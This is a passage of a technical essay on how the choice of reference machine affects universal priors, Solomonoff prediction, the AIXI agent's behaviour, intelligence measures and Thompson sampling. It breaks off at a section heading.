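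Agreement between machines of one style can't justify choosing that style. If two families of small machines ranked short strings in nearly the same order, this would be evidence that they measure simplicity in similar ways, and it might persuade people who find both families natural. But if we renamed the outputs of both families by the same rule, the correlation between their rankings would stay the same, while different strings would count as simple.

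### Conditioning on background knowledge

Another proposal keeps the machine fixed and gives it more data. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to include background knowledge y when we predict the continuation of a string x. We can supply y to the machine as an extra input, which gives more weight to hypotheses that are easy to state in terms of y. Or we can put y in front of x, which is Hutter's remedy for short strings. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend the first method for a partial theory we already trust and the second for earlier observations, though the two methods are theoretically nearly equivalent.

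There is a theorem behind this proposal. If μ is the true source and we have seen n digits, the expected error over all later digits is at most

$$\big(K(\mu\,|\,x_{1:n}) + K(n)\big)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

Here K(μ|x_{1:n}) is the length of the shortest program for μ when the machine can consult the digits seen so far, and O(1) is a constant that depends on the machine. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a source that repeats one image forever. If describing the image takes a million bits, the bound on the total error is about 693,000. Once the image has appeared, a program can copy it, so the bound on the remaining error falls to a small constant.

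Rathmanner and Hutter expect predictions to be "mostly unaffected" by the choice of machine if y is the whole of science. The tailor-made machines can still produce any prediction after y, but a much simpler machine also matches U on all of y and differs from it immediately afterwards. Suppose y has N digits, and let L be a machine that runs U and flips every output digit after the N-th. L and U assign the same prior to every string of up to N digits, so y provides no evidence for U over L. But the probability L assigns to a 1 in the next position is the probability U assigns to a 0.

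The tailor-made machines had whole strings built in, so U may have needed many extra bits to simulate them. L has only the number N built in. If N is simple, such as 10^15, U needs few extra bits to simulate L, so a limit on translation constants wouldn't exclude L.

The damage is limited. If the translation constant is 30 bits, L can never give the true data less than 2^(−30) times the probability that U gives them. Each time L gives the correct digit a thousandth of the probability that U does, it uses up about ten of those bits, so it can do this only about three times unless it gives other correct digits a higher probability than U does. But these errors can come right after the end of our present knowledge, where we wanted to use the prior to judge what that knowledge supports.

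Rathmanner and Hutter could reply that nobody would choose L. An ideal agent adopts its machine before it observes anything, and it would be a strange coincidence if the digits started flipping exactly where today's science ends. That seems right, but calling the coincidence improbable requires a probability distribution over machines, and Müller's attempt to construct a neutral one failed.

### The machine as a statement of prior knowledge

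Some people don't want a neutral machine. Solomonoff worked in a Bayesian tradition in which a prior is supposed to contain what someone already knows, and late in life he listed subjectivity among the properties of his prior. Wallace and Dowe argue in *Rejoinder*, their 1999 reply to critics, that Kolmogorov complexity permits Bayesian priors and even seems to require them. They recommend using prior knowledge where it exists.

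Their own method, minimum message length, describes data in two parts. The first part states a hypothesis, and the second encodes the data assuming the hypothesis is true. The best hypothesis is the one with the shortest total message. An efficient code uses −log₂ P bits to state a hypothesis with prior probability P, so the shortest message corresponds to the highest posterior.

Suppose a device has printed ten 0s. If a code uses four bits to state "always zero" and one bit to state "fair coin", the total lengths are 4 and 11 bits, because under "fair coin" the digits take another ten bits to encode. The seven-bit difference gives odds of 128 to 1 for "always zero". Someone who has examined hundreds of these devices and found nearly all of them random might instead use 14 bits to state "always zero". The total for "fair coin" is then shorter by three bits, which gives odds of 8 to 1 in its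 favour.

Wallace and Dowe also criticise Jorma Rissanen, who developed a rival method called minimum description length, for leaving a remainder term unspecified in one of his formulas. They say the term leaves "more than ample room" for a prior, perhaps a concealed one. Invariance theorems for universal priors have the same weakness, since their unspecified constant can be large enough to allow for any prior knowledge or prejudice about a finite list of hypotheses.

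Treating the machine as a statement of knowledge makes the choice of machine an explicit part of the calculation, but a machine implies far more than anyone knows. Suppose an engineer knows that nine in ten devices of a certain type are stuck at 0. This sets the weight of "always zero" at about 0.9 but doesn't determine how the remaining 0.1 is divided. One universal machine could give most of it to "ten 0s, then 1s", and another could give most of it to "alternating digits". After ten 0s, the chance of a 1 is about 10% on the first machine and close to zero on the second. The engineer's knowledge doesn't favour either machine, and there is no general way to work out what else a chosen machine implies, because the universal prior M isn't computable.

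### Claims that hold on every machine

We could instead keep only the conclusions that every universal machine supports. One side uses universal priors this way in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), an adversarial collaboration, meaning a paper written jointly by people who disagree. One of the two believes in a physical world that exists independently of observers. The other defends Algorithmic Idealism, the theory that a person at any moment is fundamentally an abstract pattern and that the apparent physical world emerges from how such patterns follow one another.

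In the theory's simplest version, a person's present state is a binary string x and the next state is either x0 or x1. The normalised universal prior gives the objective chance of each. Different machines give different chances, so the theory includes only statistical claims that are true for every universal machine. We also have to keep the same machine as more digits arrive.

Some claims hold whichever machine we use. For example, the chance of another 1 after n 1s approaches 100% as n grows. But on some machines, this chance is still 99% or less after a million 1s.

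For any particular string x, no claim about whether x0 or x1 is more likely to follow can pass the test of being true on every universal machine. A recoding that swaps x0 and x1 turns U into another universal machine, on which their chances are also swapped. The theory also requires its predictions to stay the same when we describe the states by different strings, as long as the new description preserves which states can follow which. Swapping the continuations of x is one of the permitted changes.

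The collaboration reads the requirement less strictly. It says the relevant predictions concern long strings and compares this with perturbation theory in physics, where calculations are valid only if some quantity is small. Nobody defines exactly how small, but physicists know how to apply such results.

To show how similar universal priors are, McQueen and Müller compare them with a fair coin and one that lands on heads 51% of the time. A run of 1,000 heads is about 400 million times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, and the ratio grows with longer runs. Two universal priors with translation constants of 20 bits differ by at most a factor of about a million on any string. However, the two priors can make opposite predictions about the next digit, whereas the coins' probabilities of heads on the next toss differ by only one percentage point.

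The difference between the strict and the relaxed reading matters for the theory's main application, the problem of Boltzmann brains. In some models of the universe, random fluctuations eventually produce far more short-lived brains with false memories than there are ordinary people. If we thought we were equally likely to be any observer with our present experiences, we should conclude that we are probably such brains and that our memories of learning physics are probably false. Algorithmic Idealism rejects this counting of observers and instead considers whether, say, the next hundred digits of experience are likely given the present state. An ordinary continuation is highly compressible, whereas a Boltzmann brain's next experiences would be mostly noise because its surroundings are chaotic.

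The critic in the collaboration objects that a Boltzmann brain's state might contain traces of its surroundings, which would make its disintegration predictable. The reply is that chaotic surroundings are almost uncorrelated with the brain, so the shortest description of its next experiences is a list of them.

Even if that reply is right, the conclusion depends on the machine. Suppose the present state x has N digits, and consider a machine that reads one bit and then runs U on the rest of its input. If the bit is 1, it keeps running U. If the bit is 0, it stops running U after printing N digits and copies the remaining input to its output. Both cases give x the same probability, so after N digits they are equally likely, and the chance that noise comes next is about one half. This machine is universal, and like L it contains little besides the number N.

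The theory's advocate recommends choosing a prior long before any exotic situation arises. This would make it hard to tailor the machine to N, but it also means the conclusion about Boltzmann brains holds only for suitably chosen machines, and the theory needs a criterion for which machines are suitable. The problem is worse for objective chances than for beliefs, because people can have different beliefs about an event, but the event is supposed to have only one chance.

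### Sets of priors

If no single prior is right, we could use a set of them and report the range of probabilities they give. Philosophers call this imprecise probability, and McQueen and Müller mention that the chances in their theory might take this form.

Start with the universal prior M of machine U, and let the set contain every universal prior that stays within a factor of 2^c of M on all strings. Let M_V be a member of the set. For two continuations a and b of a string x, M_V(xa) is at most 2^c·M(xa), and M_V(xb) is at least 2^(−c)·M(xb). Dividing one by the other gives

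$$\frac{M_V(xa)}{M_V(xb)} \le 2^{2c}\,\frac{M(xa)}{M(xb)}$$

Swapping a and b gives the lower limit. For c = 10, the odds under a member of the set can therefore be about a million times higher or lower than the odds under U. The table shows the range of possible odds when the odds under U are 1000 to 1 that the next digit is 0.

| c | Largest change in the odds | Lowest possible chance of a 0 | Highest possible chance of a 0 |
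|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 0.996 | 0.99975 |
| 5 | 1,024 times | 0.494 | 0.999999 |
| 10 | about 1 million times | 0.00095 | 0.999999999 |

With c = 5, the set no longer determines whether a 0 is more likely than a 1. Its members are guaranteed to agree on this only if the odds on U are above 1,024 to 1.

Some members come very close to these limits. One can build a member that favours a 0 after x by multiplying M by 2^(−c) and putting most of the remaining weight on strings that begin with x0, in proportion to their values under M. The remaining weight is enough if M(x0) is at most 2^(−c). With c = 10, the result stays within a factor of 1,024 of M but raises the odds of a 0 after x by a factor of more than a million.

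Whether more data narrow the range depends on the source. If the device prints 0s forever, U's odds of another 0 grow without limit. For any fixed c, every member of the set therefore assigns a high probability to another 0 from some point on. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a universal prior's confidence grows unevenly, because a break in the pattern is more likely at a number with a short description. After a million identical digits, the chance of a different one is tiny, but still higher than after 982,093. The members of a large set can therefore disagree strongly at simple numbers long after they agree elsewhere.

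For a fair coin, the range stays wide. After any number of tosses, U's odds are close to even. But for c = 10 we can again build a member that gives odds of about a million to one for heads on the next toss, and another that gives the same odds for tails. With probability 1, each member's odds eventually converge to even. However, different members are wrong at different times, so at every stage some of them give extreme odds on the next toss.

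A short list of machines avoids this. If ten people each choose a machine, with probability 1 all ten will eventually predict the tosses well, and the range of their answers will shrink towards one half. But we have to choose the list, and until enough data arrive, the range depends on that choice. If we instead put no limit on c and include every universal prior, the chance of a 0 after any string ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Halpern and Koller's procedures were similarly uninformative when they had to be invariant under every faithful change of language.

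### Logical inductors

Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, are computable procedures that assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language and keep revising them, without using a reference machine. The main requirement is that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The probabilities approach 1 for sentences that follow from the axioms and 0 for sentences that the axioms refute.

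Two logical inductors can disagree about sentences that the axioms leave undecided. Suppose the language contains infinitely many atomic sentences that the axioms don't mention. Swapping some of these sentences with their negations turns one logical inductor into another for the same axioms. If all logical inductors agreed in the limit, every combination of truth and falsity for the first n sentences would therefore have the same probability, 2^(−n), which approaches zero as n grows. But Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the limiting probabilities dominate a universal prior, so the probability that the first n sentences are all true stays above a fixed positive number however large n is. These requirements conflict, so some logical inductors must disagree. The same conflict prevents a universal prior from being invariant under every recoding.

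### Local facts instead of a universal logic

Norton thinks there is no universal logic of induction. According to his material theory of induction, facts about a particular subject determine which inductive inferences about it are good. For example, early radiochemists, including Marie Curie, prepared a few samples of radium chloride and saw that their crystals had the same form as those of barium chloride. They concluded that all radium chloride crystals have this form, at least under comparable conditions.

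A fact from crystallography justifies this inference about crystal form: each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. Generalising from some cases to all would not be enough by itself, because, as Norton points out, the same reasoning fails for most other descriptions of the samples. They were also in Paris, at a certain temperature and prepared by Curie, and nobody should infer that all radium chloride shares these properties. The inference about crystal form still carries a risk, because some substances crystallise in more than one way.

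On this view, we do not need to choose between "green" and "grue" before studying the world, because mineralogy determines which properties of emeralds we can generalise. Nor do we need a universal prior, and anyone who uses probabilities has to show that the facts justify them, as the facts do in quantum theory.

One could treat a universal prior as a default to use until such facts are available. Alan Baker defends a similar view of the rule that if all observed Fs have been G, the next one will be too. Norton replies that a default has to work most of the time, and this rule would almost always fail if F and G could be anything. The greenness of emeralds seems to confirm the rule only because we already know enough to choose a suitable example. The choice of reference machine plays a similar role for a universal prior, because it determines which patterns have short programs.

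The main objection to Norton's theory is that it leads to a regress. If an inference depends on a fact about crystals, we need evidence for that fact, and the inference from that evidence depends on another fact. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn argue that these facts must become more and more general, until they amount to an assumption that nature is uniform, which we can justify only by circular reasoning. They accept that induction may fail and try to prove that a certain way of combining prediction methods is the best available.

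Norton denies that the facts form a hierarchy. In a mature science, he says, support runs in many directions, and a result in one field may help justify a more general claim in another. Tracing these connections sometimes leads back to the starting point, but he considers such circles harmless. He compares a critic to an engineer who finds that every beam in a building has enough support and still doubts that the building can stand.

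Patrick Skeels objects that beliefs can support one another in this way because they have content, but rules of inference can't. Norton replies that a statement can both have content and serve as a rule of inference. "If A then B" is a proposition, and it also permits the inference from A to B. Similarly, the statement that samples of an element generally have uniform properties states a fact about elements and permits inferences from one sample to others.

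This answers Skeels, but mutual support alone doesn't determine which facts to believe. The generalisations of a community that has always used "grue" would support one another just as ours do. Norton can say that only true facts justify inferences, so at most one of the two communities is reasoning well, but no observation before Goodman's time t shows which.

For Norton, whether an inference is good depends on whether the fact behind it is true, even if nobody knows that fact. To know that the inference is good, we need evidence for the fact. Scientists who lack this evidence can adopt the fact as a hypothesis, but later work must then justify it. Support therefore does not depend on anyone's language or machine in Norton's theory, but people can be wrong about how strong it is.

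Norton's theory also gives no answer in some cases where a universal prior does. Suppose a device has printed ten 0s. If we know that such devices often get stuck on one digit, the ten 0s are good evidence for "always zero". If we know that they change digits after every ten, the same 0s are evidence that the next digit will be 1. If we know nothing about the device, no fact justifies either inference, and on Norton's theory the ten 0s don't support "always zero" at all.

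## How the choice of machine reaches an agent's actions

When nobody knows anything about a device, Norton can conclude that ten 0s support no hypothesis about it. An agent still has to choose an action, because even doing nothing is an action with consequences. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI can always choose, since it starts with a universal prior over the environments it might be in. Rathmanner and Hutter describe it as combining optimal inductive inference with optimal decision making. The reference machine therefore affects what the agent does as well as what it predicts, and the agent's actions determine which evidence it gets.

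### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step t, the agent AIXI chooses an action a_t, and its environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy π is a rule that picks an action for every history.

An environment ν assigns probabilities to percepts, given the agent's actions. AIXI mixes all environments that a program can approximate from below:

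$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu > 0$$

Here e_{1:t} stands for the first t percepts and a_{1:t} for the first t actions. The double bar means that the agent supplies the actions, so ξ assigns no probabilities to them. Percepts can depend on past actions but not on future ones. As with sequences, we can also get a universal mixture by feeding random bits to a reference machine, which here reads the agent's actions on a separate tape and prints percepts. Choosing the machine therefore again amounts to choosing the weights.

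AIXI is the best policy in this mixture. After history h, it chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e} \xi(e\,|\,ha)\,\big(\gamma_t\,r + \Gamma_{t+1}\,V^*_\xi(hae)\big)$$

Arg max gives the action a for which the rest of the expression is largest. The sum runs over every percept e that might follow, r is the reward in that percept, and ξ(e|ha) is the probability of e after history h and action a. The discount γ_t is the weight given to a reward at step t, and Γ_t is the sum of the discounts from step t onwards, which must be finite. V*_ξ(hae) is the highest value the agent can expect after the longer history hae. It comes from the same formula, applied one step later with "max" in place of "arg max", so the agent plans for every future step in the same way. Dividing by Γ_t makes the value a weighted average of future rewards, between 0 and 1. If several actions tie, AIXI may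 take any of them.

How heavily an agent discounts future rewards affects how much exploration is worthwhile. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) compares an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. The explorer is behind after 100 steps, with a total of 36 against 90, but ahead after 1,000, with 936 against 900. If each reward counts for 95% as much as the one before it, the explorer's weighted average reward from the start is about 0.21 per step, against 0.9 for the other agent.

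*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI "nearly parameter-free", but the discount and the reference machine still have to be chosen. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. This optimality holds by definition for every universal prior, including those that lead to terrible behaviour.

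### Actions the agent never takes

A passive predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted, so it always gets evidence of its mistakes, and Solomonoff's theorem limits their total. An agent, however, sees only what follows the action it took.

Part of the theorem carries over to agents. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that an agent's estimate of the value of the policy it is following converges to the true value with probability 1, provided the true environment has positive weight in the mixture. This result doesn't cover policies the agent isn't following. If the agent wrongly estimates that another policy is worse, it may never try that policy and so never correct the error.

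If two environments respond identically to everything the agent actually does, their relative odds never change, as with the two versions of Newton's theory. But a single different action might distinguish the environments, and the odds stay fixed only because the agent has no reason to take that action.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI's average performance would approach the best possible in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports that Laurent Orseau proved this false for every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. The proof uses an environment with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other leads through a stretch of zero rewards before the agent can return. The later the agent takes it, the more of its planning horizon this stretch covers.

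Suppose the agent took the second action infinitely often. The true value of its policy at those moments would approach zero, and so would its estimate of that value, by the convergence result for policies it follows. But this environment is deterministic, so the weight the agent gives it never falls below the initial weight w. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 in this environment, so the agent must expect at least w/2 from its best policy. This contradicts an estimate that approaches zero, so the agent eventually stops exploring.

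Suppose a second environment is identical up to that point, but the unexplored action later starts to give a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees the same percepts as before, so it never takes that action and gets half the reward it could. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". For every universal prior, however sensible, some computable environment produces it.

*Universal Intelligence* cited a theorem by Hutter as proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, this theorem caused great confusion because its statement didn't make explicit which policy produces the history. A Bayesian agent can learn to act optimally from a history produced by another policy that explores enough, but the agent may not explore enough to produce such a history itself.

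### The indifference prior

Orseau's theorem does not establish how badly AIXI can behave in ordinary environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this depends on the reference machine, and that some machines make AIXI useless.

Their first example assumes the agent has a finite lifetime, meaning it gives no weight to rewards after some step m. They prove that there is then a universal mixture under which every policy is optimal. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be any reference machine. They build the mixture from a new machine that reads m random bits before the rest of its program. At each of the first m steps, the new machine flips the agent's action if the corresponding bit is 1, then passes the result to U.

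U therefore receives a random action whatever the agent does. If an environment gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0, both actions have an expected reward of 1/2. Experience doesn't help, because each step uses a new random bit, so past percepts contain no information about which action U will receive next. All actions tie at every step, so AIXI's behaviour always depends on how its designer breaks ties.

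Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. It also has to match the agent's lifetime, so the theorem no longer applies if the lifetime gets longer and the machine stays the same. They compare this with prediction, where there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors on a sequence if the machine's shortest program is longer than m bits.

### The dogmatic prior

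The second example doesn't require a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any threshold ε above zero. They prove that there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and the value of continuing with π under ξ is greater than ε.

The proof constructs an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. From the first deviation onwards, ν pays zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is

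$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The mixture of ν and ξ is still universal, since every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight. ν and ξ give every percept the same probability while the agent follows π, so the odds of ν to ξ stay at 1 to ε. Deviating from π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under the mixture is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has a value greater than ε under both ν and ξ, so the agent keeps following it.

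*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* has a version of the proof with weights 1 − ε and ε, which makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the agent expects an average reward of 0.1 from following π. It gives 95% to the hypothesis that deviation brings zero reward forever, and 5% to the hypothesis that deviation brings a reward of 1 at every step. Deviating has an expected average reward of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the agent stays with π. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts for an agent that follows π, so after a million steps the weights are still 95% and 5%. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent earns 0.1 forever when it could earn 1, even though a single deviation would have refuted the first hypothesis.

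A change of prior this small would do little harm to a passive predictor. The new mixture never falls below a twentieth of the old one, so Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error rises by only about 1.5. The agent's loss has no such limit, because the agent never receives the evidence that would correct the prior.

The table gives Leike and Hutter's upper limit on how many extra bits the new machine needs to run the original machine's programs.

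| Weight on zero reward after deviating | Value of deviating if the other world pays 1 | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 10 |

In each row, the agent keeps to any policy π that it expects to yield more reward than the figure in the middle column. Ten bits are enough to make it accept just over a thousandth of the reward it could have. It deviates only if the reward it expects from π falls below that figure, since it then risks losing little by deviating.

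Leike and Hutter give examples of this in familiar tasks. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a prior that is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right makes AIXI do worse than random guessing. With several slot machines to choose from, such a prior can keep AIXI forever at any machine that pays something. The construction also works for other Bayesian agents if we can reweight their priors freely. However, such agents learn to act optimally in some classes of environments. One such class consists of environments with finitely many states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, provided that its planning horizon grows without limit.

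Leike and Hutter can make AIXI imitate any computable policy for as many steps as they like by choosing a small enough ε. Because discounting makes later rewards negligible, AIXI's value can be made arbitrarily close to that of the original policy in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior, at least for the histories that policy can produce.

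*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds an example for AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. AIXItl runs only policies for which it has found a short formal proof that the policy never overestimates its own expected reward. The example is a machine that spends some time searching for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, then runs the reference machine. If it found a contradiction, it would output an impossibly high value. Assuming the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, so the two machines always print the same output and define the same prior. But Gödel showed that the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so when the machine is described this way, no policy passes the test and AIXItl has nothing to run.

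### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whichever universal prior it uses. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. This guarantee is in a sense independent of the machine, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it if the class includes all the environments in AIXI's mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to any class that contains all computable environments.

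Suppose policy B beats policy A in this way. Then there is a first history after which A takes an action that B doesn't, and after which B does better in some environment. We can construct another environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is A's and reward 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B there, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is computable even if A isn't, because its program needs only a finite history and one action.

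If we count every computable environment, then some environment rewards any given choice. An agent that always presses the same button is therefore Pareto optimal, as is one that tries to get as little reward as possible. To rank policies, we have to weight the environments, and the weights depend on the machine.

### Measuring intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed such a ranking as a definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

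$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

where μ runs over the computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V_μ^π is the total reward that π can expect in μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more. Leike and Hutter use a slightly broader version that covers all the environments in AIXI's mixture, with discounted rewards. In their version, a policy's score is its value under the universal mixture at the start, which means that AIXI has the highest score on its own machine.

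*Universal Intelligence* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of an agent with a low score, because it does one complicated thing well and everything else badly. To use made-up numbers, suppose Deep Blue earns 0.9 at chess and 0.1 elsewhere, while a simple learning program earns 0.1 at chess and 0.5 elsewhere. For simplicity, assume the weights add up to 1.

| Weight of chess on the machine | Deep Blue's score | Simple learner's score |
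|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

*Universal Intelligence* concedes that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. The weights of environments change by at most a constant factor, but this bound gives little protection because scores lie between 0 and 1. If the factor is 1,024, the bound allows an agent that scores 0.5 on one machine to score anywhere from about 0.0005 to almost 1 on another.

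Leike and Hutter prove that the scores can change almost as much as possible. For any universal mixture used as the measure, they can build an AIXI on another machine that scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, by making it dogmatic about a very bad policy. They can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure, putting weight 1 − ε on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most ε, while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores within ε of the maximum.

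*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that every nontrivial optimality result for it depends on the choice of machine. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) cites this result as a reason to doubt that we can judge the intelligence of software on its own. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proposes a different way of comparing agents because an agent's score depends on the machine, and because environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine that score, although nearly all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights given to environments.

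In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) defend the measure's dependence on the choice of machine, suggesting that it could be an advantage because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure intelligence at chess, for example, one could pick a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it gives up the claim in *Universal Intelligence* that the formula depends on no subjective criteria.

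Alexander and Hutter also propose a condition that would narrow the choice of machine. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and define the dual of an environment as the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its dual. To turn an ordinary machine into a symmetric one, they start each program with a keyword that determines whether to reverse the rewards. On a symmetric machine, an agent that confuses rewards with punishments gets the negative of the score it would otherwise get, and an agent that ignores rewards scores 0.

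The condition excludes some bad machines, because it matches a threat of punishment with an equally probable promise of reward, but it still allows dogmatic ones. Suppose a machine splits nearly all its weight equally between an environment and its dual. In the first environment, the first reward is positive, and pressing any button other than the red one after that brings the worst possible rewards. In the dual, the first reward is negative, and pressing any button other than the red one after that brings the best possible rewards. The machine can be symmetric, but a positive first reward rules out the dual and leaves nearly all the remaining weight on the environment that punishes other buttons.

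### Do only contrived machines misbehave?

One could object that nobody would build an agent on these machines. Leike and Hutter say we should consider both of their constructions unnatural, and that their results can guide the search for a natural machine. *Universal Intelligence* had suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine and predicted, without proof, that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents.

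To succeed, this objection needs a definition of "natural" that doesn't assume a preferred machine, and Müller's attempt to find one failed. It also needs a proof that AIXI behaves well on every machine that meets the definition.

Limits on translation constants would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because its machine needs m extra bits to run U's programs, which is a million bits for a lifetime of a million steps. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude because its machine needs only a few extra bits to run U's programs. Leike and Hutter's upper limit on the extra bits U needs to run that machine's programs is the length of a program for U on itself, plus the complexities of π and ε, plus a constant. If π is "always press the red button" and ε is 1/32, both are simple, so each machine can imitate the other with few extra bits. Leike and Hutter add that such a limit only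 moves the problem, since somebody still has to choose the machine from which to measure.

Small differences in program length can keep threats and promises from cancelling on an ordinary machine. A program that punishes every departure from π should be about as long as one that rewards it, but if the punishing program is five bits shorter, the odds are 32 to 1 in its favour, or 97% against 3%, which is more lopsided than the worked example. Minor details of a programming language can produce a five-bit difference, and as long as the agent follows π, it gets no evidence that would correct it. An ordinary machine also has a vast number of other programs that affect the value of a departure, and these might outweigh the threat. Nobody seems to have calculated the balance for any particular machine.

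Experimental evidence is limited. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the Legg-Hutter measure into a practical test by running agents in environments sampled at random from a simple universal machine called BF. The test gave sensible results with BF, the first and only machine the researchers tried, and minor modifications to BF left the results qualitatively the same. The researchers describe this as one data point. It suggests that a test based on an ordinary machine can rank agents plausibly, but it doesn't show whether an agent with beliefs based on that machine would explore enough to correct them.

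So no one has proved that only contrived machines make AIXI act badly. A natural machine might keep AIXI from following an arbitrary policy just because it expects a penalty for deviating, but by Orseau's theorem, AIXI would still stop exploring too early in some computable environments.

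## Attempts to make universal agents less dependent on their prior

AIXI can stop exploring when the environments in which exploring would increase its reward have too little weight to affect its choices. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for problems such as choosing among slot machines, occasionally makes the agent act as if an unlikely environment were the real one.

### Acting on one environment at a time

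*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapts Thompson sampling to the kind of agent that Hutter studies. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, so an environment with a posterior of 5% has a 5% chance of being drawn. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry less than a fraction ε of the total weight. If each reward counts for 95% as much as the one before it and ε is 1%, the effective horizon is 90 steps. Over the agent's life ε shrinks to zero, so the horizons get longer.

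Let μ be the true environment, π_T the Thompson sampling policy and h_{<t} the history before step t. The theorem is

$$E\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_T}_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The bracket contains the gap between the best value any policy could achieve from that point on and the value of Thompson sampling. E averages over the histories that the agent and μ produce together. This property is called asymptotic optimality in mean. Since the gap always lies between 0 and 1, the theorem is equivalent to saying that, for any given margin, the probability of a larger gap goes to zero.

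The proof assumes that the true environment belongs to a countable class, such as all computable environments, and has positive weight. Its only other assumptions are the conditions on rewards, discounts, actions and percepts in AIXI's definition, so the result holds for every reference machine.

Under the dogmatic prior from the previous section, AIXI never deviates from its policy, because the environment that punishes deviation has 95% of the weight and the favourable one only 5%. A Thompson sampler draws the favourable environment once in every 20 draws on average, and then it deviates and finds out which hypothesis is right. More generally, the posterior of the true environment doesn't go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and sees how much reward the best policy for that environment earns. An environment that wrongly predicts a higher reward loses its weight once the agent draws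 it and tests the prediction.

The prior still determines how long this takes, and the theorem gives no rate. With horizons of 90 steps, the average wait is about 1,800 steps if the favourable environment has a weight of 5%, and about 97 billion if it has a weight of 2^(−30). The mixture ξ is also one of the lower semicomputable environments, and an agent that draws ξ acts like AIXI. As Leike and colleagues point out, the posterior of ξ always equals its prior. An agent that gives ξ a weight of 99.9% therefore acts like AIXI on 999 of every 1,000 draws, which leaves one draw for any other exploration.

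The mistakes may also never stop. In one of their examples, a two-step detour could start giving a high reward at any time, but never does. The agent keeps drawing environments in which the detour is already rewarding, and because it commits to each draw for a whole horizon, it takes the second step even when the first has already gone wrong. With a discount of 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value each time. It makes this mistake infinitely often, though the probability of making it at any given step shrinks to zero.

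Thompson sampling can also look wasteful to someone who trusts the prior. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99, and exactly one of 100 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. With a discount of 0.95, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and, over 100 steps, loses 1 unit of reward compared with always playing the best machine. A Thompson sampler instead picks one of the 100 others at random and plays it as though it were known to pay 1. Even if it picks again as soon as a machine pays nothing, it tries about 50 machines and loses about 50 units.

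### What exploration costs

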